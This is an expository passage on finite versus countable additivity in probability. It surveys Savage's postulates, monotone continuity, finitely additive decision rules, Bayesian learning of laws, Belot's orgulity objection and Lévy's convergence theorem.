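Comparing two currencies shows the conflict. Suppose an agent in the fair infinite lottery values a dollar equally whichever number wins, and a token is worth $1/n$ dollars if number $n$ wins. As shown in the section on Dutch books, the agent will give the token away for nothing, and de Finetti's definition does not count this as a sure loss in dollars. But measured in tokens, the agent loses exactly one whichever number wins, which is a sure loss of a fixed size. If no prize has a constant value, there is no reason to measure the loss in dollars rather than tokens, and the agent fails the coherence test.

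A countably additive agent does not have this problem. If number $n$ has probability $p_n$ and these probabilities add up to 1, a token is worth $\sum p_n/n$ dollars, which is more than zero. The agent's prices in tokens correspond to another countably additive probability, in which number $n$ has probability proportional to $p_n/n$, so the agent is coherent in both currencies.

Savage's theory contradicts the third claim. It assumes that for every outcome there is a *constant act*, which yields that outcome in every state. Gaifman and Liu regard this as highly counterintuitive. For a traveller who goes to the airport, one outcome may be "arriving by plane at noon". The constant act for this outcome would have to bring the traveller to the destination by plane at noon even if the airline cancels the flight. A realist in Neth's sense can reject the first claim instead, but must explain what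 makes beliefs coherent if preferences do not.

Seidenfeld and Schervish also turned Dubins's coin and lottery example into a money pump of the kind described in the previous section.

### Monotone continuity

The most common repair is to restrict events to a σ-field, such as the Borel events, and require countable additivity. Savage accepted that one could reformulate his theory this way. In 1964 the statistician Cesáreo Villegas found the condition on comparative beliefs that makes the resulting probability countably additive.

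*Monotone continuity* requires that if each event in a sequence contains the next, and the agent considers every event in the sequence at least as probable as $A$, then it also considers their intersection at least as probable as $A$. The fair infinite lottery violates this. For every $n$, "the winning number is above $n$" is more probable than "the winning number is even", but the intersection of the events "the winning number is above $n$" is empty, because no number is above every $n$. Villegas proved that a probability representing the agent's comparisons is countably additive if and only if the comparisons satisfy monotone continuity. Liu translates the condition into an eighth postulate about preferences between bets.

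This repair restores dominance. Suppose act $f$ is never worse than $g$ and is better throughout an event $E$ of positive probability. Let $E_m$ be the part of $E$ on which $f$'s utility exceeds $g$'s by more than $1/m$. The events $E_m$ increase with $m$ and their union is $E$, so by continuity some $E_m$ has positive probability. For that $m$, $f$'s expected utility exceeds $g$'s by at least $P(E_m)/m$.

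The economist Kenneth Arrow defended monotone continuity as a "harmless simplification almost inevitable in the formalization of any real-life problem", a remark that Mackenzie (2019) quotes with approval in *A foundation for probabilistic beliefs with or without atoms*. The assumption is harmless in at least one sense, because no finite record of choices between bets could show that an agent with finitely additive beliefs violates it. If a finitely additive probability accounts for finitely many of the agent's comparisons, a countably additive one does too. The events in those comparisons divide the states into finitely many cells, and moving each cell's probability to a single state inside it gives a countably additive probability that agrees on all of them. De Finetti could still reply that an undetectable violation is not a mistake.

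An agent whose events are restricted to a σ-field has no probability for sets outside it and cannot evaluate acts that depend on them. Stinchcombe observes, however, that changing a permitted act's outcome in any one state, to any outcome, always yields another permitted act. Liu adds that the Borel events include every set that economists and probability theorists need in practice.

However, restricting the events does not help an agent with countably many states. Any σ-field on a countable set divides the states into countably many smallest events, which the agent cannot subdivide. Under the sixth postulate, each of these has probability zero, so countable additivity fails as before. Such an agent can be countably additive only by giving up arbitrarily fine partitions.

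Its beliefs then contain *atoms*, events of positive probability that cannbe divided into less probable events of positive probability. Villegas's proof that monotone continuity guarantees a countably additive probability does not cover beliefs with atoms. In general, comparisons that look reasonable may not match any probability. Mackenzie cites a 1959 example by Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg with finitely many states, and Liu notes that five states are enough.

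Mackenzie proves that, given monotone continuity, either of two further conditions guarantees a unique countably additive probability. The first is that some event without atoms is at least as probable as its complement. The second is that for each atom there are countably many disjoint events, each less probable than the atom, that form three groups, each at least as probable as the atom. Suppose the states have probabilities 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, each nine tenths of the one before. The six states after any given state form three pairs, each more probable than that state, so these beliefs satisfy the second condition.

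Savage hoped that countable additivity would also make his seventh postulate mostly unnecessary. The first six postulates establish expected utility only for acts with finitely many outcomes, and an agent might evaluate other acts differently. In an example that Liu takes from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, prizes have utilities $\tfrac12,\tfrac23,\tfrac34,\dots$, and the agent adds a bonus to expected utility. The bonus is the limit, as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, of the probability of a prize whose utility is within $\varepsilon$ of 1. The bonus is zero for any act with finitely many outcomes. But a fair infinite lottery over the prizes has an expected utility of 1 and a bonus of 1, so the agent values it at 2.

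Continuity would always reduce this bonus to zero. But Liu reports that Seidenfeld and Schervish found other cases in which expected utility fails even with countable additivity, so some version of the seventh postulate is still needed.

### Adding ideal states

Stinchcombe keeps the preferences of Savage's agent and changes the description of the world. For the fair infinite lottery, this means adding *ideal states* in which the winning number is larger than every ordinary number. The original probability then extends to a countably additive probability on the larger space, which assigns the ideal states a total probability of 1.

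A single ideal state called "infinity" would not be enough, because it would be indivisible and have probability 1, whereas the original agent may give the even numbers probability 1/2. The smallest suitable space has an ideal state for every free ultrafilter on the natural numbers, and that state counts as even when the ultrafilter contains the set of even numbers.

In the ideal states, act $B$ pays the limit of $1+1/n$, which is 1 dollar, the same as act $A$. $B$ is better only in the original states, which now have a total probability of zero, so the tie is no longer paradoxical. One can treat the delayed-signal example the same way, by assigning the agent's probability to ideal states in which the signal comes later than every finite step.

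One drawback is that the agent can no longer assign a probability to every set of states in the larger space. The space also has peculiar mathematical properties, and the method requires a notion of closeness between outcomes so that acts have limits. De Finetti rejected proposals of this kind because they assign the missing probability to "new fictitious entities". Stinchcombe prefers to think of the added states as real but initially unobserved.

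The reinterpretation does not change the agent's preferences, so the agent is still indifferent between $A$ and $B$. The reinterpretation accounts for this indifference by treating the agent as certain that none of the ordinary states obtains. This may suit an agent whose list of possibilities was incomplete, but it is an odd description of an agent who is certain that someone has drawn a natural number.

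### Fewer events and simpler acts

Savage required only finite additivity, but his proof needed a σ-field of events, a mismatch that he admitted "may seem peculiar". Gaifman and Liu prove that a finitely additive probability exists even if the events are closed only under finite combinations. They assign utilities only to acts with finitely many outcomes, which lets them replace Savage's full set of constant acts with two that the agent does not value equally.

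With finitely many outcomes, dominance cannot fail, whether or not the probability is countably additive. One example is an endless series of fair coin tosses in which the events are the finite-history events. The first $n$ tosses divide the sequences into $2^n$ events, each with probability $2^{-n}$, so arbitrarily fine partitions exist. As the first section showed, every finitely additive probability on these events is countably additive, so Savage's postulates do not require a choice between the two rules on this domain. But the agent has no belief about whether a 1 will ever appear, and cannot evaluate an act that pays $1/n$ dollars if the first 1 comes at toss $n$.

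Gaifman and Liu defend the smaller domain with a principle they call *conceptual realism*. On this view, a theorist should give an ideal agent only abilities the theorist can make sense of. In his later paper, Liu applies the principle to sets too irregular to have a length. We can imagine an agent that draws every logical consequence of its beliefs because we understand each step, but we have no comparable understanding of what it would be to weigh bets on these sets.

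Liu therefore recommends assuming countable additivity on a σ-field by default and weakening it if a problem requires that. The principle is a good reason to give up the universal domain, but it does not determine which additivity rule to adopt on a smaller domain. Merely finitely additive probabilities can be very simple there, as the first section showed.

### Decision rules that require finite additivity

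Finite additivity also has advantages in statistical decision theory. A decision rule specifies what to do for each set of data, and its *risk* is its expected loss, which depends on the unknown truth. One rule dominates another if its risk is never higher and is sometimes lower. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. A *minimax* rule has the lowest possible worst-case risk, and a *Bayes* rule has the lowest average risk under some prior.

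*What finite-additivity can add to decision theory* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2019) begins with an example in which countably additive methods leave a gap. A forecaster announces a probability $p$ for an event and $1-p$ for its complement. The loss is the sum of the two squared errors, plus half a point for each forecast on the wrong side of 1/2. A forecast of exactly 1/2 counts as wrong for whichever event occurs.

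| Forecast $p$ | Loss if the event occurs | Loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Just below 1/2 | Just above 1.5 | Just below 0.5 |
| Exactly 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Just above 1/2 | Just below 0.5 | Just above 1.5 |

The two losses for a forecast at a distance $\delta$ from 1/2 add up to $2+4\delta^2$. Suppose the forecaster wants expected losses of 1.25 and 0.75. It can get arbitrarily close by choosing a forecast just below 1/2 with probability 3/4 and one just above 1/2 with probability 1/4. But the expected losses always add up to more than 2, and some other randomization, with forecasts closer to 1/2, has a lower expected loss in both cases, so the forecaster can keep improving without ever reaching an admissible rule.

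Schervish and colleagues fill the gap with a finitely additive randomization that gives probability 1 to every interval from $1/2-\varepsilon$ to 1/2. Its expected losses are exactly 1.5 and 0.5. Mixing three parts of it with one part of its mirror image above 1/2 gives expected losses of exactly 1.25 and 0.75.

Schervish and colleagues prove that if losses have a lower bound and both priors and randomizations may be finitely additive, then every inadmissible rule is dominated by an admissible one, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule, and every problem has a minimax rule. Comparable theorems for countably additive probabilities need further assumptions, such as continuous losses. They also prove a result that supports Bayesian reasoning itself. If a rule with bounded risk is not a Bayes rule under any prior, another rule has lower risk by at least some fixed amount, whatever the truth is.

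Finitely additive priors are also an alternative to the improper priors discussed in the section on non-conglomerability. Heath and Sudderth (1978), in *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility*, show that decisions based on an improper countably additive prior can be incoherent. They construct finitely additive priors that are unchanged by symmetries such as shifts along the number line, and calculate the resulting posteriors.

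These results do not guarantee that every finitely additive agent has a best option. Schervish and colleagues describe a prior under which an unknown number is certain to be positive but smaller than any positive number one can name. In a dollar version of their example, the agent chooses an interval between 0 and 1. It loses at least a dollar if the number is inside the interval, and it also pays 10 cents times the length it leaves out. The interval from $1/n$ to 1 has an expected cost of $10/n$ cents, so a larger $n$ is always better, but no choice has an expected cost of zero.

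A forecaster also could not carry out these randomizations. Any number it announced would be some definite distance below 1/2, and a number closer to 1/2 would have given a smaller total loss.

### The game in which the larger integer wins

Finitely additive randomizations cause a further problem when two agents use them against each other. Suppose two players each name a positive integer, and the one with the smaller number pays the other a dollar. If one player's strategy is countably additive, then for some $N$, that player's number is at most $N$ with probability at least 99 percent. The opponent can name $N+1$ and win at least 99 percent of the time. The same holds for any probability below 1, so no countably additive strategy guarantees either player better than an almost certain loss.

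Now suppose both players draw their numbers from fair infinite lotteries. If we fix the first player's number, whatever it is, and average over the second player's, the second number is larger with probability 1, so the first player expects to lose a dollar. If we instead fix the second player's number and average over the first player's, the first player expects to win a dollar. The payoffs are bounded, so under countable additivity the order of averaging would make no difference. Here it determines which player is expected to win, as in Lévy's example of two numbers.

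The minimax theorem of Schervish and colleagues depends on the same choice. Their calculations average over the data, the randomization and the prior, which can be done in six orders. They chose the order closest to classical decision theory, which fixes the truth before averaging over the randomization. If we treat the opponent's number as the truth, a fair infinite lottery beats every fixed number with probability 1, so it is a minimax strategy. But the opponent can use the same reasoning, and the two players cannot both win.

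Adding ideal numbers does not settle the matter, because if both players draw ideal numbers larger than every ordinary one, the rules of the game do not determine whose is larger. Stinchcombe, who studied finitely additive strategies with Christopher Harris and William Zame in 1995, reports that adding ideal strategies to a game parallels adding ideal states to a decision problem only if the order of averaging does not matter.

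## Learning that a law holds

The two additivity rules also lead to different accounts of learning from experience. Suppose two agents watch an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and each gives probability 1/2 to the law that every observation is 0. One agent, the *learner*, spreads the other half over the possible times of the first 1, giving probability $\tfrac12\cdot2^{-k}$ to step $k$ for $k=1,2,3,\dots$. The other, the *doubter*, distributes it according to the delayed-signal belief from the first section, under which a 1 is certain to come but has probability 0 of coming by any given step.

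The law guarantees that the first $n$ observations are 0s, so Bayes' rule reduces to

$$P(\text{law}\mid n\text{ zeros})=\frac{P(\text{law})}{P(n\text{ zeros})}.$$

The first $n$ observations are all zeros if the law holds or if the first 1 comes after step $n$. The learner assigns these possibilities a total probability of $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot2^{-n}$, so the learner's probability for the law after $n$ zeros is $1/(1+2^{-n})$. After ten zeros it is 1024/1025, or about 0.999. The doubter assigns probability 1 to $n$ zeros whether or not the law holds, so the doubter's probability for the law stays at 1/2 for every $n$.

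Yet the doubter is more confident than the learner about the next observation. After ten zeros, the learner gives another 0 a probability of 2049/2050, while the doubter is certain of it.

Intermediate cases are possible. Suppose the law starts with probability $p$, and let $d$ be the limit, as $n$ grows, of the probability that the law has an exception, but not in the first $n$ steps. As the agent sees more steps without an exception, the law's probability rises towards $p/(p+d)$. Countable additivity requires $d=0$, so the limit is 1. If an agent gives the law probability $\tfrac12$ and splits the other half equally between the learner's timing of the first exception and the doubter's, then $d=\tfrac14$ and the law's probability never gets above $\tfrac23$. As Bartha points out, an agent that spreads its probability for the first exception evenly over all steps can't confirm the law with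 any finite run of data.

### Whether a law holds, and which one

Agents usually have more than one law to consider. Pomatto and Sandroni (2017), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Inductive Inference*, let the agent sort all infinite sequences into laws and non-laws. The laws might be the periodic sequences, or the *computable* ones, which some computer program could print. Any classification will do if it meets three conditions:

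- There are only countably many laws.
- Each law has positive probability, and so does the set of all non-laws.
- Every finite history is the beginning of some law and of some non-law.

The first condition follows from the second because, for each positive integer $k$, at most $k$ sequences can each have a probability of $1/k$ or more, so only countably many can have positive probability. Under the third condition, no finite amount of data proves that a law holds or shows which law it is.

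Let $A$ be the set of laws, $\omega$ a particular law, and $\omega^t$ the event that the first $t$ observations agree with $\omega$. The agent *learns that some law holds* if, for every law $\omega$,

$$P(A\mid\omega^t)\to1\quad\text{as }t\to\infty.$$

It *learns which law holds* if, for every law $\omega$,

$$P(\{\omega\}\mid A\cap\omega^t)\to1\quad\text{as }t\to\infty.$$

After a million 0s, an agent may be sure that it faces a law but still be unsure whether the law is "always 0" or "0 for two million steps, then always 1". Pomatto and Sandroni associate doubt about whether any law holds with David Hume, and doubt about which law holds with the philosopher Nelson Goodman, though only as a mnemonic.

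The separation theorem shows that an agent can be able to learn which law holds without being able to learn that some law holds, and the reverse. Mixing two beliefs in equal parts gives an agent of the first kind. One belief, $C$, is countably additive, gives every law positive probability, and gives $A$, the event that some law holds, probability 1. The other, $S$, gives every finite history the same probability as $C$ does, but gives $A$ probability 0. Such an $S$ exists because every finite history is the beginning of some non-law, so $S$ can move all the probability that $C$ gives a history onto non-laws that begin with it.

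$C$ and $S$ predict any data equally well, so no evidence favours either, and the agent's probability that some law holds stays at 1/2. But given that some law holds, $S$ no longer contributes to the agent's probabilities, and $C$ converges on the right law because it is countably additive. If $C$ has a weight of one in a million instead, the agent's probability that a law holds never rises above one in a million.

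For the reverse case, suppose that the laws are the computable sequences, and mix three beliefs in equal parts: $C$, the delayed-signal belief, and certainty of one particular non-computable sequence that begins with a 1. Every sequence with exactly one 1 is computable, so the delayed-signal belief also gives $A$ probability 1. A single 0 eliminates the non-computable sequence, and the agent is then certain that some program could print the data. But if $C$ gives "always 0" a probability of 1/4, the agent's probability for that law only tends to

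$$\frac{1/4}{1/4+1}=\frac15$$

as zeros accumulate. Pomatto and Sandroni find this combination remarkable, because the agent trusts itself to determine whether a program is at work but not to identify the program, which is arguably the simpler task.

### The structure theorem

An agent has both abilities if and only if its probabilities are countably additive on the smallest class of events that contains every finite history and every law and is closed under "and", "or" and "not".

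The proof starts from the identity

$$P(\{\omega\}\mid\omega^t)=P(\{\omega\}\mid A\cap\omega^t)\;P(A\mid\omega^t).$$

The left side tends to 1 exactly when both factors on the right do. By the ratio formula, the left side equals $P(\{\omega\})/P(\omega^t)$. The agent therefore has both abilities exactly when, for every law, the probability of the law's first $t$ outcomes converges to the probability of the law as $t$ grows. This is Kolmogorov's continuity condition, applied to one law at a time.

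These single-law conditions are enough for the whole class, because every event in it is a finite-history event with finitely many laws added or removed. As the first section explained, the agent's probabilities for finite-history events have exactly one countably additive extension. In this extension, each law's probability is the limit of the probabilities of its first $t$ outcomes. An agent with both abilities gives each law this limit, so it agrees with the extension throughout the class. Conversely, countable additivity on the class implies continuity for each law.

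The doubter's beliefs can be defined on this class without an ultrafilter or the axiom of choice, because every event in the class contains either finitely many or all but finitely many of the sequences with a single 1.

The set $A$ of all laws is not in the class, and an agent can have both abilities while violating countable additivity elsewhere. Suppose an agent mixes, in equal parts, $C$, a fair coin, and a third belief that gives every finite history its fair-coin probability but gives probability 1 to the sequence being computable. If a law holds, the agent will identify it, because $C$ gives the law's first $t$ outcomes at least some fixed positive probability, while the other two beliefs give them only $2^{-t}$. But if the data look like coin tosses, the fair coin and the third belief predict them equally well, so the agent stays near 1/2 on whether a program could print the data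 and cannot recognise randomness.

### Predicting without believing the law

The doubter predicts 0s perfectly without becoming more confident that the law holds. Pomatto and Sandroni prove that good prediction of this kind needs only finite additivity. If a law $\omega$ has positive probability, then for every $k$

$$P(\omega^{t+k}\mid\omega^t)\to1\quad\text{as }t\to\infty.$$

Let $p_t$ be the probability of the law's first $t$ outcomes. Each longer history is a special case of the shorter one, so $p_t$ never increases. It also never falls below $P(\{\omega\})$, so it has a positive limit $L$. Therefore

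$$P(\omega^{t+k}\mid\omega^t)=\frac{p_{t+k}}{p_t}\to\frac LL=1.$$

The proof gives a stronger result than the theorem states, because its bound does not depend on $k$. Since $p_{t+k}$ is at least $L$ for every $k$, the conditional probability is always at least $L/p_t$. Once $p_t$ is within 1 percent of $L$, the agent is about 99 percent sure of the next $k$ outcomes, however large $k$ is.

The rest of the theorem concerns events that finite data can verify, such as "a 1 eventually appears". If such an event is true, some finite history guarantees it, and any agent that conditionalizes is certain of it from then on.

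Pomatto and Sandroni connect their theorem to de Finetti's claim that Bayesians have in effect solved the problem of induction, because "everything reduces to the notion of conditional probability". De Finetti mostly discussed induction for exchangeable observations, but the theorem does not assume exchangeability or any other relationship between past and future.

The theorem assumes that the agent gave the law a positive probability at the start. An agent certain it is watching a fair coin gives the next 0 a probability of 1/2 even after a million 0s, because its $p_t$ shrinks to zero. The theorem therefore does not explain why an agent should expect one pattern to continue rather than another. Pomatto and Sandroni expect a version to hold for laws that involve chance, but they consider a matching structure theorem a very difficult problem.

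### Is guaranteed success a merit?

Under countable additivity, the agent is also certain that it will eventually find the truth about much more than individual laws. For any hypothesis whose truth depends only on the full sequence of observations (more exactly, any Borel event), it gives probability 1 to *convergence to the truth*, meaning that its probability for the hypothesis will tend to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false. Many Bayesians have used the theorems behind this result, covered in the next section, to answer the complaint that prior probabilities are merely subjective.

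Scientific realists have also used convergence theorems against sceptics who deny that science can converge on the truth. Juhl and Kelly questioned this use in *Realism, Convergence, and Additivity* (1994). The familiar claim is that an agent almost surely reaches the truth if it gives the hypothesis positive probability. Juhl and Kelly observed that the agent may still fail in uncountably many circumstances, even when a trivial method would succeed in all of them.

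For example, suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to every observation being 0 and 1/2 to the observations being flips of a fair coin, and the hypothesis is that every even-numbered observation is 0. The trivial method of accepting the hypothesis until an even-numbered observation is 1 gives the right answer in the long run on every sequence. The agent's initial probability for the hypothesis is 1/2, but if the first observation is 1, only the fair coin remains possible, and that probability drops to 0 permanently. Uncountably many sequences begin with 1 and satisfy the hypothesis, and the agent is wrong about all of them.

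The agent counts as almost sure to succeed because it gives these sequences a total probability of zero. Juhl and Kelly argue that the general guarantee of this kind depends on countable additivity. Khan and colleagues quote their description of countable additivity as "a powerful axiom for scientific realism", which deserves much more scrutiny than a technical convenience.

### Belot's charge of arrogance

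The philosopher Gordon Belot turned the guarantee into an objection in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), whose title uses an old word for pride. He considers agents that must decide whether a sequence belongs to some countable set, such as the set of periodic sequences, when every finite history is compatible with both answers.

An agent might give half its belief to a fair coin and half to a list of all the periodic sequences, with 9/10 of that half on the first, 9/100 on the second and so on. An adversary can make this agent keep changing its mind forever about whether the data are periodic. The adversary first shows data from some periodic sequence. This sequence keeps all its weight while each observation halves the fair coin's, so the probability of "periodic" eventually rises above 1/2. The adversary then chooses observations that contradict the most probable periodic sequence not yet ruled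 out. Each one removes at least nine tenths of the remaining weight on periodic sequences but only half of the fair coin's, so the probability of "periodic" eventually falls below 1/2 again. The adversary can repeat these two steps without end.

This trick works against every agent that is *open-minded* in Belot's sense, which means that, whatever it has seen so far, some further data would bring its probability for the hypothesis to at least 1/2 and other data would bring it below 1/2. The sequences that defeat such an agent are also typical in a topological sense. In a game where two players take turns adding a finite block of observations to the data, a set of sequences is *comeagre* if the second player can always force the resulting sequence into it. An adversary who moves second can change an open-minded agent's mind on every turn, whatever the other player does. The set of sequences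 that defeat the agent is therefore comeagre, although the agent gives it probability zero.

Belot objects that countably additive agents must be certain they will succeed, which amounts to "forbidding a reasonable epistemological modesty". Belot does not blame Bayesians for the failure itself, since every open-minded method fails on typical sequences. Adjusting the prior doesn't help much. An agent can move a little probability onto countably many of the sequences it would fail on, but it will fail on infinitely many others and be just as certain of success.

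Belot argues that the sequences that defeat the agent are unlike far-fetched sceptical scenarios, such as deception by a demon, because nothing in them is hidden and observation eventually refutes every sequence except the true one. Another response is to forbid open-minded priors, but an example of Belot's makes this hard to accept. An observer records, second by second, which of two points on Saturn's moon Hyperion is closer to the centre of Saturn. If the moon's motion is chaotic, the record may imitate a periodic one for long stretches. It would be strange if rationality required the observer to think that some finite record could settle for good whether the full sequence is periodic.

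Forbidding open-minded priors does not solve a related problem. A Bayesian agent that forecasts snow every day is certain that its forecasts will match the observed frequencies in the long run, both on days when it gives snow a probability of at least 50 percent and on the other days. But if it snows on exactly the days when the forecast is below 50 percent, the forecasts are badly wrong on both kinds of day. Belot shows that every Bayesian forecaster fails on typical sequences.

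The objection's strength depends on how much topological typicality should matter to an agent. An agent tossing a coin it knows to be fair is certain that the frequency of heads will converge to 1/2. Yet on a topologically typical sequence, the frequency comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. If rationality required giving every comeagre set positive probability, an agent could not rationally hold ordinary beliefs about a fair coin.

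Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, reply that Belot needs only the weaker premise that it is sometimes permissible to give positive probability to a comeagre set of failures. They compare this with de Finetti's lottery argument, which also defends only a permission. They still think Belot needs to explain when and why an agent's confidence should follow topology.

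### Humble agents

In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) answers Belot by dropping countable additivity. Elga calls an agent humble if it is less than certain that its opinions will converge to the truth. The doubter is humble about its law because it gives the law probability 1/2 and will stay at 1/2 forever if the law holds. It therefore gives probability 1/2 to never finding out whether the law holds.

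In Elga's own, more extreme example, as described in *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2020), the agent gives probability 1 to becoming certain of the wrong answer about whether the frequency of 1s converges to 0.9. One can build such an agent by letting a fair infinite lottery pick the step $N$ at which a process changes, much as in de Finetti's example from 1930. With probability 1/2, each observation independently has a 10 percent chance of being a 1 up to step $N$ and a 90 percent chance afterwards. Otherwise, the two chances are swapped.

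Since $N$ exceeds any given number with probability 1, the agent always assumes that its data come from before the change. If exactly one of the first ten observations is a 1, the data favour the process that starts at 10 percent by $9^8$ to 1, or about 43 million to one. The agent is then almost certain that the frequency will converge to 0.9. But if the process did start at 10 percent, the change eventually comes, and about 90 percent of the later observations are 1s. The agent still assumes that the change lies ahead, so it concludes that the process started at 90 percent and that the frequency will converge to 0.1. The same happens in reverse if the process started at 90 percent, and the agent can foresee all of this before the first observation.

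Nielsen and Stewart strengthen Elga's reply. They prove that for any agent, some finitely additive agent makes the same predictions about finite histories and gives probability 1 to every comeagre event. This second agent is therefore modest wherever its failures are typical. They also answer Pomatto and Sandroni, who thought that dropping countable additivity might not eliminate arrogance, because some merely finitely additive agents are still certain that they will discover whether a law holds. Nielsen and Stewart reply that other finitely additive agents are not certain of this, which is enough to answer Belot's complaint that rationality forbids modesty.

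### Modesty that changes nothing

Gong and colleagues deny that these agents are modest in any ordinary sense. They call a sequence *deceptive* for a hypothesis if the agent's probability converges to certainty of the wrong answer. The agent cannot tell this certainty from a correct one, so it acts the same way in both cases, even though it gave deception a positive probability at the start.

In one example, an agent mixes two beliefs in equal parts. One belief is countably additive and exchangeable, and it gives every finite history positive probability. The other comes from an ultrafilter and gives probability 1 to every comeagre event. The hypothesis is that the frequency of 1s swings between 0 and 1 forever. The exchangeable belief gives this hypothesis probability 0, and the ultrafilter belief gives it probability 1.

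For each $n$, the ultrafilter belief gives probability 1 to one particular history of length $n$. These histories are the beginnings of a single infinite sequence. As in the delayed-signal example, the belief gives probability 1 to the data eventually departing from this sequence, but probability 0 to their departing by any given step. Once they depart, only the exchangeable belief remains, and the agent becomes certain that the hypothesis is false. The agent therefore gives probability 1/2 to becoming wrongly certain that the hypothesis is false. After the departure, it acts exactly like an agent that was never modest.

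The agents that keep all their original finite predictions have a different problem, which is that data cannot change their probability that the frequency of heads oscillates forever. An agent that gives probability 1 to every comeagre event is certain of this from the start, and remains certain after a billion tosses with a steady 50 percent of heads. Mixing this belief with a countably additive one that makes the same finite predictions lowers the probability to, say, 1/2, but it then stays at 1/2 whatever the data.

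Countably additive agents can also fall for deceptive sequences. An agent with exchangeable beliefs is certain that the frequency of 1s will converge, and remains certain even if it never does. Gong and colleagues object specifically to calling an agent modest when it gives deception a positive probability. This objection does not apply to the doubter, at least for its law, because the doubter correctly rejects the law if a 1 appears and otherwise remains undecided. It can therefore never learn that the law holds.

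### What a designer gains and loses

The choice matters most to an agent's designer if the agent's decisions depend on the whole infinite future. Suppose the agent can pay 10 dollars for a receiver that earns 100 dollars if a 1 ever comes, however late. After ten 0s, the learner expects to earn about 10 cents and declines. The doubter expects to earn 50 dollars and buys the receiver, and would still buy it after a billion 0s. If the doubter discounted the future, as in the section on updating, it would decline too.

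An agent required to be countably additive can come to rely on a law and stop protecting itself against exceptions. But its designer has to decide how it spreads its belief over the time of the first exception, and this choice determines how fast it learns. If the learner gave a first exception at step $k$ a probability of $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1{k(k+1)}$, its probability for the law after ten 0s would be 11/12 instead of 1024/1025.

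The designer also cannot use the agent's confidence in its long-run success to judge whether a learning problem is hard. Belot contrasts estimating a coin's bias with estimating the chances in a process with infinitely many possible outcomes. For the coin, every prior that gives some probability to each range of biases leads to the truth, except on freak runs of data. With infinitely many outcomes, David Freedman showed in the 1960s that typical priors fail for typical values of the chances, although some priors always work. Countably additive agents are equally certain of success in both problems.

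Allowing merely finite additivity lets a designer build in doubt about a law without changing any prediction about a finite stretch of data. But no run of data that fits the law can remove this doubt, and in cases like those of Gong and colleagues, the doubt does not stop the agent from becoming certain of something false. The designer also has to specify the agent's beliefs about the infinite future separately.

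Countable additivity allows doubt to last a long time. With weights proportional to $1/(k(k+1))$, the learner still gives an eventual exception a probability of about one in a million after a million 0s, and this probability keeps shrinking as more 0s arrive.

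## Which convergence theorems survive without countable additivity

A countably additive agent is certain that its beliefs about any Borel event will converge to the truth. Some finitely additive agents, like the doubter in the previous section, lack this certainty, but others keep it. How much they keep depends on the kind of convergence.

Suppose again that an agent observes an endless sequence $\omega$ of 0s and 1s and gives every finite history positive probability. Let $\omega^n$ be the event that the first $n$ observations agree with $\omega$, and let $1_A(\omega)$ be 1 if $A$ is true on $\omega$ and 0 if it is false. The agent's error about $A$ at step $n$ is the distance between $P(A\mid\omega^n)$ and $1_A(\omega)$.

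### Lévy's upward theorem

In 1937 Paul Lévy published the theorem behind the agent's certainty. If $P$ is countably additive, then for every Borel event $A$

$$P\bigl(\{\omega: P(A\mid\omega^n)\to 1_A(\omega)\}\bigr)=1.$$

One can prove this in three stages, each of which uses countable additivity once.

The approximation step uses a finite-history event $C$ chosen so that $S$, the event that exactly one of $A$ and $C$ occurs, has very small probability. Countable additivity guarantees that such a $C$ exists for every Borel event $A$. Once the observations settle whether $C$ occurs, the agent's error about $A$ is at most $P(S\mid\omega^n)$, unless $S$ occurs.

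*Crossing.* Let $D_k$ be the event that the agent's probability for $S$ first exceeds some threshold $\delta$ at step $k$. Given any history on which this happens, $S$ has a probability above $\delta$, so for every $N$

$$P(S)\;\ge\;\sum_{k=1}^{N}P(S\cap D_k)\;\ge\;\delta\sum_{k=1}^{N}P(D_k).$$

The probability of crossing the threshold by step $N$ is therefore at most $P(S)/\delta$. The argument so far needs only finite additivity, but extending the bound to the probability of *ever* crossing requires countable additivity.

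The error now stays within $\delta$ from some step on, except on an event of small probability. We can repeat the argument for $\delta=\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\tfrac14,\dots$, with exceptional events of probability below $\varepsilon/2,\varepsilon/4,\varepsilon/8,\dots$. By countable additivity, the union of these events has probability below $\varepsilon$, and outside it the error tends to zero. Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, the error tends to zero with probability 1.

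### Three kinds of convergence

This proof establishes more than the theorem states, because it gives, for every accuracy $r$, a single step after which the error is below $r$ on every sequence outside the exceptional event. If this can be done for every $\varepsilon$, the convergence is *almost uniform*. *Almost-sure* convergence requires only that the error tends to zero with probability 1, so the step may depend on the sequence.

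By Dmitri Egorov's theorem, almost-sure convergence implies almost-uniform convergence under countable additivity. For a given accuracy $r$, consider the set of sequences on which the error tends to zero but exceeds $r$ at some step after $n$. As $n$ grows, this set shrinks to the empty set, so its probability tends to zero by continuity. One can therefore choose a deadline for each of the accuracies $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\dots$ and combine the exceptional events as in Lévy's theorem.

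Without countable additivity, a sequence can converge almost surely without converging in probability. Nielsen (2019), in *Essays on Learning and Induction*, illustrates this with a fair infinite lottery. Let the error at step $n$ be 1 if the winning number is above $n$ and 0 otherwise. Whichever number wins, the error eventually drops to 0 and stays there. But for every $n$, the agent assigns probability 1 to the error still being 1 at step $n$, so the error does not converge to 0 in probability.

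*Convergence in probability* also fails in the lottery. It requires that, for every accuracy $r$, the probability of an error above $r$ at step $n$ tends to zero as $n$ grows. Almost-uniform convergence implies both of the other kinds under finite additivity alone.

### Nielsen's two conditions

Nielsen asked which finitely additive agents converge to the truth for every Borel event, and published the answer as a journal article in 2021. It relies on two conditions, which restore the approximation and crossing stages of the proof:

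- *Approximation property.* For every Borel event $A$ and every $\varepsilon>0$, there is a finite-history event $C$ such that the probability that exactly one of $A$ and $C$ occurs is below $\varepsilon$.
- *Countable additivity on conditional hitting times.* For every Borel event $A$ and every threshold $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the probabilities that the agent's belief in $A$ first exceeds $\delta$ at step 1, at step 2 and so on add up to the probability that it ever exceeds $\delta$.

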